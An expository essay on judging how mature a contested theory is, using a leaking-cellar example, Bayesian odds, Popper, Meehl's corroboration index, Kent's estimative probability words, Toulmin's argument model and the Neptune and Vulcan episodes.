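# How to Judge Whether a Contested Theory Is Mature: Definite Claims, Warrant, Evidence and Answers to Objections

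## What does it mean to call a contested theory mature?

A theory's maturity is how far people have developed it so that others can test and judge it. Here, a theory is any connected set of claims meant to explain or predict something. Examples include continental drift, a forecast with its model, and a structured argument with its premises. A theory is contested when informed people keep disagreeing about it.

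People who disagree about a contested theory mostly argue about whether it is true, and often they can't settle that yet. They can usually settle whether the theory is developed enough for anyone to find out. The four criteria for judging this are definiteness, warrant, evidence, and answers to the standard objections. The example of a wet cellar shows how they work.

Suppose the owner of the cellar says that something is wrong with the drains. Her builder has a more developed theory, which is that a joint in the downpipe on the east wall leaks, so water collects at the foot of that wall within twelve hours after any day with more than ten millimetres of rain.

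A theory is definite to the degree that people who disagree about it would still agree, given how its proponents have stated it, on what would make its claims false. The builder's theory is definite because if the floor were dry the morning after a very wet day, neither he nor the owner could reasonably deny that the theory was false. The owner's theory is much less definite, since it is compatible with nearly any pattern of damp.

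Warrant is the stated account of which observations would support the theory, which would count against it, and why. If the builder pours coloured dye into the gutter and coloured water appears on the cellar floor, that supports his theory, because water has no other route from the gutter to the floor. Puddles during a dry fortnight would count against it.

Direct evidence is an observation of what a theory claims, under the conditions the theory specifies. The builder would have direct evidence if he opened the wall in heavy rain and saw water run from the joint into the cellar. Indirect evidence bears on a theory only through a further assumption, such as an analogy or an extrapolation. For example, the house next door may have the same make of downpipe, and its joint may have failed last year. That supports the builder's theory only if the two pipes have aged alike.

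A standard objection is one that informed critics raise repeatedly and that a newcomer to the dispute would soon meet. If a builder claims that a cellar is wet because water is coming through the wall, any surveyor will object that the cause could be condensation. The builder can answer this by taping a sheet of foil to the wall for a few days. Moisture on the room side of the foil points to condensation, while moisture behind it points to water coming through the wall.

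The list as a whole does not seem to have a standard source, and its parts come from largely separate literatures. The demand for definite claims owes most to Karl Popper's work on falsifiability and to forecasters, who write down in advance what will count as a correct prediction. Warrant comes from the study of argument. The distinction between direct and indirect evidence has a long history in both law and the philosophy of science, and formal debate has always required participants to answer objections. Thomas Kuhn's better-known five criteria for choosing between scientific theories only partly overlap with the list.

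### Maturity, truth and probability

A mature theory can be false. A builder may state exactly how he thinks water gets into a cellar, pour dye in at that point, and find none of it in the cellar. An immature theory can also be true, and it can stay immature for a very long time. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, points to some two thousand years of atomic speculation that produced one inadequate version of the atomic theory after another before a successful one emerged. The speculators were right that atoms exist, but they had no theory that anyone could put to much use.

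A theory can become more mature and less probable at the same time, because maturity requires definite claims. Making a theory more definite by adding to what it claims can never make it more probable, and usually makes it less so, because two claims together are at most as probable as either one alone. For example, "Water is getting in from outside" is true if the joint leaks, the wall has a crack, or the drain floods, while "The joint leaks" covers only the first of these cases. Someone who wants above all to be right therefore has a reason to stay vague, and a theory may be highly probable only because it claims very little.

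What evidence does to a theory's probability is the business of Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to use in terms of odds, which compare two rival theories. Call them H1 and H2, and call the observation E:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

P(E | H1) is the probability of the observation if the first theory is true. The left side is the odds after the observation. On the right side, the first fraction is the odds before the observation, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the first theory is true divided by its probability if a named rival is true.

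Suppose the cellar's owner at first thinks condensation is three times as likely as a leaking joint, so the odds on a leak are 1:3. After heavy rain overnight, she finds water at the foot of the east wall. She would have given this a probability of 0.8 if the joint leaks and 0.2 if the trouble is condensation, which wets the floor on some mornings whatever the weather. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, so the odds on a leak rise from 1:3 to 4:3. If no third explanation is possible, the probability of a leak is now four in seven, or about 57 per cent.

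A third explanation is usually possible. Rain also raises the groundwater, and if rising groundwater would have produced the same puddle with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio between the joint and the groundwater is 1. The puddle after the storm then gives the owner no evidence about which of those two is to blame, although it gives her a good deal of evidence about condensation. A likelihood ratio always compares two theories, so it makes no sense to ask how strongly an observation supports a theory without naming the alternative.

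The arithmetic also shows why maturity matters to anyone who cares about truth. To use the rule, the owner had to assign a number to P(E | H), and the builder's theory was definite enough for her to do so. "Something is wrong with the drains" is not, since it doesn't specify when or where the water will appear. Two people who both believe it could assign quite different probabilities to the same puddle, and each could conclude that the puddle had proved them right. Definiteness and warrant make a likelihood ratio possible. The evidence then determines the ratio's value, and many standard objections amount to the complaint that somebody has left out a rival.

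### Accepting, using and pursuing a theory

A verdict on a theory's maturity is of little use until we know what someone wants to do with the theory. To accept a theory is to take it as the best available description of its subject. Philosophers disagree about how much belief this involves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, the strong form of realism that became prominent in the 1970s equates accepting a theory with believing it to be at least approximately true. Bas van Fraassen, the best-known opponent of that view, holds that a person who accepts a theory need only believe that it is right about what people can observe.

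Using a theory means relying on it in practice, and people do this with theories they do not accept. As Laudan observes, Newtonian mechanics still works very well in a wide range of applications, though physicists no longer think it strictly true. Cardinal Bellarmine was likewise willing to treat Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy as a useful tool for accounting for what astronomers observed, while Galileo held that the planets actually go round the sun.

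Pursuit is the judgement that a theory deserves further work, and it requires less support than acceptance does. In the late nineteenth century, physicists had no consistent model of the atom. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one difficulty was that the spectra of gases required atoms that vibrate, while their specific heats required atoms that are rigid. A physicist of the 1880s could reasonably have declined to accept atomism for that reason and still have spent a career working on it.

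Low maturity is a strong reason against accepting a theory but only a weak reason against pursuing it. It may even be a reason to pursue it, since work could make the most difference to an undeveloped theory. Whether to use the theory depends almost entirely on how much harm an error would do. If resealing the joint costs forty pounds and digging up the drains costs four thousand, the owner would be sensible to reseal the joint first, even on evidence that would not convince a surveyor. Many disputes over speculative theories confuse these attitudes, with one side defending pursuit and the other attacking acceptance.

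### The senses of "warrant"

The name of the second criterion, "warrant", is awkward because philosophers already use the word for at least two other things. In Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, a warrant is what justifies the step from data to claim. In the builder's case, it is the general statement that water from that gutter can reach the cellar floor only through the joint. In Alvin Plantinga's theory of knowledge, warrant is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it, and Plantinga attributes it to mental faculties that work properly in a suitable environment. Philosophers of science often use the word more loosely, to mean something close to "justification", as when Laudan asks whether a theory's success gives a warrant for concluding that the things it postulates exist.

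The sense of "warrant" that matters for maturity is closest to Toulmin's. It includes his licence, which explains why an observation bears on the theory, and adds a list of the observations that would count for or against the theory. A theory can have a warrant before anyone has made those observations, and can keep it even if they go against the theory. Unlike Plantinga's warrant, which is a property of a person's belief, this warrant is a property of what a theory's proponents have written, so a reader can check for it without first deciding whether they are right.

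### What philosophers have meant by a mature science

Philosophers of science have used the word "mature" for decades, mostly to describe whole fields. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* and later papers, Lakatos (1968) judged science by research programmes, which are series of theories that share core assumptions and a plan for developing them. He contrasted mature science, which consists of such programmes, with a patched-up pattern of trial and error. Researchers in a mature programme can foresee much of the next round of theory from the plan, while those working by trial and error wait for a theory to fail and then mend it.

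In the 1980s, Mario Bunge graded fields by their theoretical and experimental tools. His scale has five stages, from unchecked speculation and unchecked data to comprehensive mathematical theories, precise measurement and experiments on things nobody can perceive. The second stage, protoscience, has hypotheses and some observation but no experiments. The scale is easy to apply to fields, but it does not work well for single theories, because a well-developed field can contain a half-formed theory and someone can state a fully testable theory in a field with hardly any tools.

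The most developed dispute over the word "mature" comes from scientific realism, the view that well-confirmed scientific theories are approximately true and that the things they postulate exist. Its main support is the no-miracles argument, which holds that the success of our theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version in 1975.

Critics object that this argument commits the base-rate fallacy. It goes straight from "success would be surprising if the theory were false" to "the theory is probably true", and leaves out how likely the theory was to be true to begin with. Suppose that one in a hundred proposed theories is approximately true, and that a true theory succeeds 95 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent. The likelihood ratio of success is then 19. By Bayes' rule, success raises the odds that a theory is true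 from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99, which is a probability of only about 16 per cent. Worrall (2012), in *Miracles and structural realism*, replies that the fallacy arises only if one formalises the argument in ways that people should always have recognised as inappropriate, and he thinks the intuition behind the argument survives. Whoever is right, realists have an interest in starting from a pool of theories of which a larger share are true than of all those ever proposed.

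Realists use the word "mature" to limit which sciences their claims cover. Laudan quotes Putnam's claim that "terms in a mature science typically refer", meaning that something in the world roughly fits them. By this standard, Dalton's "atom" and Mendel's "gene" refer, but "phlogiston" does not. The other realist claims that Laudan collects are that the laws of a mature science are typically approximately true and that its later theories keep earlier ones as limiting cases. For example, Einstein's equations reduce to Newton's at speeds much lower than that of light.

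Realists needed the restriction because the record of successful theories is poor without it. Laudan lists a dozen theories that he judges were successful and well confirmed in their day, but whose central terms we now think refer to nothing. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston, the caloric fluid once thought to be heat, and the ether once thought to carry light. He also cites unsuccessful theories whose postulated entities do exist, such as Prout's hypothesis that the atoms of heavy elements consist of hydrogen, which met one apparent refutation after another through most of the nineteenth century.

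A realist can shorten the list by saying that humoral medicine was never a mature science. Laudan has two objections to this. The first is that "mature" has no independent content. The realists he has in mind generally define a mature science as one that has passed a "threshold of maturity", after which each theory is a limiting case of its successor. Mature sciences then preserve their earlier theories by definition, and no historical example could show otherwise. Władysław Krajewski, one of these realists, admitted this. He claimed instead that every branch of science crosses the threshold at some period, and thought that historians could test this claim. Laudan answers that they could not. If no science had crossed the threshold yet, a defender could say that each of them eventually would. If one seemed to have crossed it, nobody could know that the next change of theory would fit the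 pattern.

He also objects that realism was meant to explain why science works, and a good deal of science worked long before anyone would have called it mature. A realist who explains only the success of mature sciences has given up most of that task. The restriction also doesn't remove all the awkward cases, since several come from nineteenth-century mathematical physics, and Putnam himself says that physics counts as mature if any science does.

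Stathis Psillos gives the fullest reply in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*. He takes the idea of a "take-off point" from Richard Boyd and defines it without reference to what happened later. A discipline has taken off when it has a body of well-entrenched background beliefs that mark out its subject, guide research, and limit which hypotheses people put forward. Rival theories normally share these beliefs. In his account, the study of heat reached that point once researchers took for granted that perpetual motion is impossible, that heat flows only from a warm body to a cold one, and that Newton's laws of mechanics hold. Historians would have to determine when a given discipline reached it. This meets the first complaint fairly well, since a historian could find that a discipline had entrenched background beliefs yet its theories failed to survive.

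Psillos also tightens the notion of success, which partly answers the second complaint. Anyone can make a theory fit known facts by writing them into it, so only its success in novel prediction needs explaining. He counts a prediction as novel if the phenomenon was unknown, or if it was known but played no part in building the theory. People knew about the tides long before Newton, but he didn't use them to construct his theory of gravitation, which still predicts them. John Worrall had proposed a similar test for maturity itself in 1989, counting a science as mature once it has theories that predict general types of phenomena that nobody wrote into them.

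Using both requirements, Psillos removes the humours and several other entries from Laudan's list. He concedes that this is not enough, because the caloric theory of heat and the nineteenth-century theories of the optical ether meet both requirements and scientists now regard them as false. He therefore divides each theory into parts. He argues that the parts that produced the successful predictions have mostly survived into current science, and that only those parts ever deserved belief. Laudan had anticipated this kind of reply and thought it would weaken the realist's position. If a successful test supports only some of a theory, its deepest claims may be among those left untested, and those were the claims the realist most wanted to defend. It is also hard to tell which parts of a current theory produce its successful predictions before the theory has been replaced.

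In *Realism, Approximate Truth, and Philosophical Method*, Boyd argues more from the methods of mature inquiry than from the record of particular theories. Scientists routinely redesign their measuring procedures in light of new theory, and the redesigned procedures work. He thinks the only plausible explanation is that the theories behind them were near enough to the truth in the relevant respects. Boyd acknowledges an obvious difficulty. Any consistent theory is approximately true in some respect, so the claim is trivial until the realist says which respects count, and a realist who does so with current science in hand seems to be rigging the result. This is Laudan's dilemma about "mature" applied to "approximately true". Boyd answers that historical explanations generally need such details filled in case by case, and that there can be good reasons for how they are filled in.

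Boyd's account of evidence in the same essay is useful whether or not one accepts realism. He holds that a successful prediction significantly supports a theory only if the theory is a serious candidate given what scientists already accept, the observation tests it against other serious candidates, and the experimenters have controlled for the sources of error that accepted background theories suggest. All three conditions depend on shared beliefs. A mature field already has these beliefs, which spares individual theorists a great deal of work.

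Shared belief can also be wrong. Laudan points out that structural geology was successful between about 1920 and 1960, even though geologists were fundamentally mistaken about many of the mechanisms involved and denied that continents move sideways. By Psillos's standard, the field had very plausibly taken off. Geologists presumably used the fixity of the continents, among other entrenched beliefs, to decide which hypotheses to take seriously. The field's maturity therefore counted against Alfred Wegener's theory of drifting continents, which geologists did not take seriously even though it was nearer the truth.

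Anyone judging a contested theory has to do without some of what the realists rely on. A definition that depends on whether later theories preserve this one is no help while the dispute is still going on. The take-off point is no help either where the two sides lack common background beliefs, which is normal in a new subject and a frequent reason why its theories are contested. Critics then cannot fill the gaps in a theory from an agreed textbook, so its proponents have to write down what they are claiming, what would count against it and which rivals they have considered. The four criteria are for judging how much of that they have done.

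## Is the claim definite enough to be wrong?

The builder who blames a leaking joint has taken a risk, because a dry floor after heavy rain would prove him wrong. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper judged how informative a theory is by the observations it rules out. He called these observations the theory's potential falsifiers, and the whole class of them its empirical content. On this view, "something is wrong with the drains" has very little content, and "the cellar will be either wet or dry tomorrow" has none.

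In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled growing dissatisfied in 1919 with Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's psychology. In one of his examples, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save it. A Freudian can explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, so one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Supporters admired how much these theories could explain, but Popper objected that neither Freud's theory nor Adler's ruled out what either man did.

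The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later objected that Freud made many claims that could be shown wrong, and that Freud withdrew some of them when the evidence went against them. That is a good reason to judge claims one at a time, since a school of thought can make some claims that rule out a great deal and others that rule out nothing.

Two claims are easiest to compare when everything that would refute one would also refute the other. A circle is a special case of an ellipse, so any observation that refutes "planets move in ellipses" also refutes "planets move in circles", while many observations refute only the claim about circles. That claim therefore has more content, although it is false. Popper also counted how many observations a refutation needs. Three positions of a planet fix a circle, so a fourth can contradict it, whereas an ellipse takes five to fix and a sixth to contradict. Neither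 method helps much with comparing theories about different subjects or measuring how much more content one theory has than another.

### Putting a number on the risk

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who admired Popper, wanted a measure that scientists could apply to their own predictions. Meehl (1990), in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, begins with the example of weather forecasts. A theory that correctly predicts only that it will rain sometime next April is unimpressive. One that correctly predicts which five days it will rain is more interesting, and one that also predicts the amount for each day deserves serious attention. Each forecast rules out more possibilities than the one before, so its success would be a less likely coincidence if the theory had no truth in it.

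His corroboration index turns this into a formula:

C = (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S)

S is the range of values that were possible on background knowledge alone, which Meehl called the *Spielraum*. I is the width of the interval the theory allows. D is the error, the distance from the observed value to the nearest edge of that interval, and it is zero if the value falls inside. Meehl called the first bracket intolerance, and the second measures closeness.

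Suppose that, judging by past records, a town's April rainfall could be anywhere from 0 to 100 millimetres. One forecaster predicts 40 to 50 millimetres, and 55 fall. Her interval is 10 millimetres wide and she missed by 5, so her score is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Another forecaster predicts 10 to 90 millimetres. He does not miss, but his interval is 80 millimetres wide, so his score is 0.2 × 1, or 0.2.

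Meehl (1992), in *Cliometric Metatheory*, observes that scientists give more credit for a narrow prediction that just misses than for a wide one that succeeds. A strict follower of Popper would have to say that the narrow prediction was refuted and the wide one survived. Meehl thought the scientists were right. Hardly any theory is exactly true, so he cared more about how close a theory comes to the truth than about whether it passed.

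Many predictions in psychology specify only a direction, for example that two traits are positively correlated. A correlation can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a theory that predicts a value above zero allows half the range. Ladislas Nalborczyk points out in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* that such a prediction scores 0.5 if it is right and less if it is wrong.

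In psychology, almost everything is correlated with almost everything else, which Meehl called the crud factor. When he and David Lykken tested all the pairs in one set of variables, 92 per cent were significantly related. For example, the shop courses that boys preferred at school were related to the Lutheran synod they belonged to. On a personality questionnaire, men and women differed significantly on 507 of 550 items. A psychologist who predicts only that two groups will differ has therefore ruled out almost nothing, and one who also predicts the direction will be right about half the time by luck.

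In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), Meehl noted that physicists usually predict a number, so finer measurement leaves less room for error and makes the test harder to pass. But if a theory predicts only the direction of a difference, a larger sample makes some difference easier to detect, so the chance of finding one in the predicted direction rises towards one half even if the theory is worthless.

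A claim that predicts only the direction of an effect is sometimes definite enough. In another long paper from 1990, Meehl gives the example of fertiliser. If fertilised plots yield more corn in England, India and Iowa, nobody has another explanation, and the practical claim was only that fertiliser helps. In personality and social psychology, by contrast, he thought a group of graduate students could find a dozen rival explanations for most results in a morning.

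The index has serious weaknesses. The score depends on S, which can be a matter of opinion. If the second forecaster could persuade people that 400 millimetres of rain had been possible, his score would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 without any change in his forecast. The formula can also give a high score to a prediction that is precise but wrong. A third forecaster who named exactly 20 millimetres would have missed by 35 and still scored 0.65, more than any correct prediction of a direction can score. In simulations, Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, likewise found that a prediction's precision affected the index far more than its accuracy did. Meehl himself called his indexes crude. The formula is most useful for making people state how wide a range their theory allows and what was possible anyway.

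### Words that hide disagreement

Most contested claims are stated in ordinary words rather than as intervals, and people can agree on the wording without agreeing on what it means. In the best-known example, from March 1951, the Office of National Estimates, which wrote intelligence forecasts for the US government, judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

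Sherman Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who had helped write the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had worked on the sentence together and agreed on its wording. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

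Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that assigned numbers to a few expressions. "Probable" meant about 75 per cent, give or take 12, and "probably not" meant about 30 per cent, give or take 10. Using that chart, the board members at the two extremes would have had to choose opposite expressions, and they would have discovered their disagreement before the estimate was issued. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark later surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

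A number does not make a single forecast refutable in Popper's strict sense. Nobody attacked Yugoslavia in 1951, which is compatible with odds of both 65 to 35 and 20 to 80. But a forecaster who gives numbers can be wrong over many forecasts. If she says "80 per cent" for each of a hundred unrelated events and only forty happen, her figures were almost certainly too high. Forecasts of a "serious possibility" cannot be checked even in this way. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that research on forecasting is effectively limited to clearly defined events with numerical odds, so the accuracy of experts who make vaguer forecasts is largely unknown.

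The Yugoslav estimate was vague about the event as well as the odds. "Attack" might or might not cover a raid by a few hundred Bulgarian border troops, or an uprising inside Yugoslavia that Moscow had armed. Decision analysts test for this kind of vagueness with what is usually called the clairvoyance test or the clarity test. A claim passes if someone who knew every future fact, but couldn't read the forecaster's mind, could settle it without asking what it meant. "Satellite forces will attack Yugoslavia in 1951" fails, while "At least a thousand troops from Soviet-allied states will enter Yugoslavia without its government's consent before 1 January 1952" comes much closer to passing.

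The improved forecast would count as false even if a force of nine hundred men seized a border town. Every definition precise enough for the clairvoyant to judge excludes some cases that people cared about and includes some that they didn't. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence have the same problem.

The test also fits some claims badly, such as the claim that American aid prevented an attack in 1951. A clairvoyant who knows everything that ever happens still does not know what would have happened without the aid. Most theories about causes contain claims of this kind, and it would be silly to reject them all as vague. It is more sensible to apply the test to predictions drawn from the theory, such as what the Soviet archives will contain when they open.

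### Claims that a definition has emptied

A claim can be clearly worded and still be impossible to refute, because its key term is defined by the result. Critics have often made this objection to the theory of natural selection, using the slogan that the fittest survive. If "the fittest" means "those that survive", the slogan means only that the survivors survive. Popper once called the theory almost tautological, but he withdrew the charge in the late 1970s.

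The charge is right if an animal's fitness is simply the number of offspring it leaves, because then no observation could conflict with "fitter animals leave more offspring". The usual reply is that biologists should define fitness differently. In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty defined it as a propensity, an organism's tendency to survive and reproduce in a given environment. On this definition, actual survival is evidence of fitness but can be misleading. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other has five children, the survivor was not fitter, because both had the same tendency to survive and reproduce.

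The theory has content because biologists can often say which traits should help before they count the survivors. In the 2000s the geneticist Michael Majerus released nearly five thousand peppered moths near Cambridge, where the air was no longer sooty. If birds find moths by sight, they should have eaten a larger share of the dark ones, which stand out on clean bark. They did. If they hadn't, this account of why dark moths had become rarer would have been in doubt.

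The reply concedes something to the critics. "Organisms with a greater tendency to reproduce will, on average, reproduce more" is still close to a truth about probability, and no experiment with moths tests it. The testable claims are that traits vary, that offspring inherit them, and that a particular trait affects reproduction in a particular place. A general principle may help scientists decide which of these claims to look for, but it should not get the credit when one of them succeeds.

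The same fault occurs outside biology whenever people apply a term only after they know the outcome. If an economist infers what people want entirely from what they choose, the claim that "people choose what they most want" cannot be wrong. The remedy is again to find a way to tell, before the outcome is known, whether the term applies.

### From words to equations

Meehl (1978) recalled that the concept of "level of aspiration" filled the psychology journals when he was a student in the late 1930s and early 1940s. Decades later he looked it up in recent textbooks and found a couple of sentences or nothing. Psychologists had simply lost interest, and he thought this was a common fate for theories in his field. *When the Numbers Do Not Add Up* (2021) puts much of the blame on psychological theories being mostly verbal. At best they predict whether something will be larger or smaller, but not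 by how much.

One proposal in the recent debate over weak theory in psychology is to write verbal theories as formal models. *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers* (2021), by Donald Robinaugh and colleagues, uses panic attacks as an example. In 1986 the psychologist David Clark explained them as a vicious circle in which a person notices a racing heart, takes it as a sign of catastrophe, and becomes frightened, which makes the heart race faster. Robinaugh's group pointed out that this account doesn't specify how strongly each step affects the next or what shape the effect has.

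A simple model shows why that matters. Suppose each unit of bodily arousal produces *b* units of perceived threat, and each unit of threat produces *a* units of arousal. Each cycle then multiplies arousal by *ab*. If *ab* is 0.5, an initial arousal of 10 falls to 5, then to 2.5, and dies away. If *ab* is 1.5, it rises to 15, then to 22.5, and keeps rising forever. Both versions match Clark's description of fear and arousal reinforcing each other, but neither produces a panic attack, which comes on suddenly, peaks within minutes and then subsides.

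To get an attack of that shape, a modeller has to add things that the verbal account leaves out. The effect of arousal on perceived threat might be weak at first, then steep, then level, so that a small rise in arousal fades while a larger one grows into an attack. Something must also end the attack, and the model that Robinaugh's group built includes a slower process that brings arousal back down. Each addition can be wrong, so a psychologist now has several claims to check instead of one plausible story, including a claim about recovery.

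Stating a theory as a model also lets other people check it. Barry Markovsky (1997) complains in *Evolution and Nebulousness in Theories* that social theorists often write in vague terms and then act as if nobody else were qualified to derive predictions from their theories. Anyone can run a model to get its predictions, so its author can't later dismiss them as a misunderstanding of the theory.

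However, putting a theory into equations doesn't guarantee that it rules much out. A model with enough adjustable quantities can reproduce almost any course of arousal, so it allows nearly the whole range and would score close to zero on Meehl's index. The modeller may also make choices that Clark didn't, and if the model fails, Clark could fairly reply that he never committed himself to that curve.

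### The case against early precision

New theories usually get some things wrong, and their authors need time to find out which. Every theory conflicts with some observations at first, so Meehl argues, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, that theories would be "strangled at birth" if scientists abandoned them at the first failed prediction. An author who has to supply exact figures in the first year will either invent them or give up.

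Early definitions can also do harm. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier held that all acids contain oxygen, and he named the element from the Greek for "acid-former". Muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, was plainly an acid, so chemists concluded that it contained oxygen that nobody had yet extracted. In 1810 Humphry Davy argued that it contained none. Davy could refute Lavoisier's claim partly because it was definite. The claim had held chemists back because it had become part of what they meant by an acid.

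False precision is a different danger, because it makes a theory look more developed than it is. Kent's first chart had eleven expressions, each with its own odds. He soon decided that these distinctions were "unjustifiably sharp" for the evidence that intelligence officers had, so his later chart had only five levels, with wide margins. Even then, one colleague accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". The first rainfall forecast's score of 0.855 is also slightly too precise. Its third decimal place means nothing, because the same forecast would have scored 0.87 if the records had made 110 millimetres possible instead of 100.

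A precise figure adds content to a claim only if its author will admit the claim was wrong when the figure turns out to be wrong. Suppose the builder says that the joint leaks after 11.7 millimetres of rain. If water appears after 9 millimetres and he doesn't count that as an error, he was really claiming only that the joint leaks after a good deal of rain.

These objections are reasons not to demand exact numbers too soon, but a claim can be definite without them. Meehl recommends theories of intermediate strength, which predict a range, the sign of a change or the shape of a curve. He cites the physicist Wilhelm Wien, who studied the light that hot bodies give off. In 1893 Wien could not calculate how bright such a body would be at each wavelength, but he could still rule out many possible results. He showed that the curve of brightness against wavelength must keep the same form as the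 temperature changes, so that doubling the absolute temperature halves the wavelength at which the light is strongest.

It therefore seems fair to ask the author of a young theory for a direction or a shape, along with a plain statement of which terms are still provisional. Someone who wants others to accept the theory, or to spend a lot of money on the strength of it, should have to offer more. A reader can put these questions to a claim at either stage:

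1. What would we never observe if this were true, and would its supporters and its critics give the same answer?
2. How much of what could have happened anyway does the claim allow?
3. Could someone who knew every future fact settle it without asking what the words meant?
4. Can we tell whether the key term applies before we know the result?
5. If the result fell just outside the stated figure, would the author admit to having missed?

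## What would count for the theory, and what against it?

People who agree on what would make a claim false can still disagree about whether a particular observation is evidence for it. Toulmin's model of argument, from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), is a way to make them state their reasons.

In Toulmin's example, a speaker claims that Harry is a British subject, and a challenger asks what the speaker has to go on. The speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin called this the data, and later the grounds. A challenger who accepts the grounds can still ask how they lead to the claim. The speaker then gives the warrant, which is that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. If the challenger doubts the warrant too, the speaker cites its backing, the British Nationality Acts. The word "generally" is a qualifier, needed because there are exceptions, such as if neither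 of Harry's parents was British or if he has changed his nationality. Toulmin called these exceptions conditions of rebuttal.

A warrant is a general rule, so it permits the same step for anyone else born in Bermuda. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, points out that several rules may fit one argument. For example, people who argue that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal, may be relying on the rule that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, or on the broader rule that anything no more dangerous than some legal thing should be legal. The broader rule would cover many more substances, because some legal activities, such as climbing cliffs without a rope, are more dangerous than drinking alcohol. Hitchcock thinks there is usually no fact about which rule the argument "really" assumes, and that the useful question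 is whether any of them is well established.

Frans van Eemeren and two colleagues objected in 1984 that nobody can tell warrants from grounds in practice. Hitchcock tried to tell them apart in 50 arguments he sampled at random from books in a university library, and had trouble with only one. But he did the sorting himself, so the exercise doesn't show that two readers would agree.

The model also fits scientific arguments. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed measurably from its calculated path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier claimed that an unseen planet was pulling it. His grounds were the errors in Uranus's position. His warrant was that a planet leaves its calculated path only when something missing from the calculation pulls on it, and the backing was the success of Newton's mechanics over a century and a half. The argument would fail if the old observations of Uranus were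 inaccurate, if the calculations contained a mistake, or if gravity did not quite follow Newton's law so far from the Sun.

### Which assumption is to blame?

Those exceptions complicate a simple picture of falsification. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the logic behind Popper's view with ravens. A single white raven disproves the claim that all ravens are black, which no number of black ravens can prove.

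Ravens are an easy case because the claim yields a prediction without any help. Nobody can work out where Uranus will be from Newton's laws alone. An astronomer also needs the masses and positions of the Sun and the known planets, the assumption that there are no other large ones, and enough optics to trust the telescope. These are auxiliary assumptions, claims outside the theory that the prediction also depends on. If T is the theory, A₁, A₂ and so on are the auxiliary assumptions, and O is the predicted observation, a failed prediction has this form:

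If T, A₁, A₂, … are all true, then O is true.
O is false.
So at least one of T, A₁, A₂, … is false.

When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine which of the assumptions behind it is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all our beliefs in 1951, so philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem. Quine concluded that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes to our other beliefs.

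People can still have good reasons for blaming one assumption rather than another. Suppose an astronomer of the 1840s was 90 per cent sure of Newton's theory and 60 per cent sure that there were no more large planets, and thought the two questions were independent. She would have assigned these probabilities:

| | No more large planets | Another large planet |
|---|---|---|
| Newton right | 0.54 | 0.36 |
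| Newton wrong | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The trouble with Uranus rules out the top left cell. If the trouble was equally likely in each of the other three cases, she should divide their probabilities by their total, 0.46. Her confidence in Newton then falls from 90 per cent to 78, and her confidence that there are no more large planets falls from 60 per cent to 13. The philosopher Jon Dorling used similar calculations in 1979 to argue that one failed prediction can barely reduce confidence in a theory yet greatly reduce confidence in an auxiliary assumption.

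Le Verrier blamed the auxiliary assumption and calculated where the missing planet should be. In September 1846 he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory. Galle found Neptune on the first night he looked, within a degree of the predicted place. John Couch Adams had made similar calculations in England.

The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun moves slowly round, and in 1859 Le Verrier found that it was moving faster than Newton's theory implied, by about 38 seconds of arc a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. He again suggested unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault then reported seeing a small dark body cross the Sun, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, especially during eclipses, and a few thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1894 Asaph Hall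 instead proposed changing Newton's law, so that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2. This fitted Mercury but turned out not to fit the Moon. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915, by which time the accepted figure was about 43 seconds.

Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet in both 1846 and 1859, and he was about as justified the second time as the first. Lakatos's test for a change to auxiliary assumptions, as Buchholz and Raidl describe it, is whether the change adds content. Both proposals pass because each gave astronomers something new to look for. Claiming that Vulcan was real but too dark for any telescope would have been an ad hoc change, one that removes a failed prediction without adding a new testable one.

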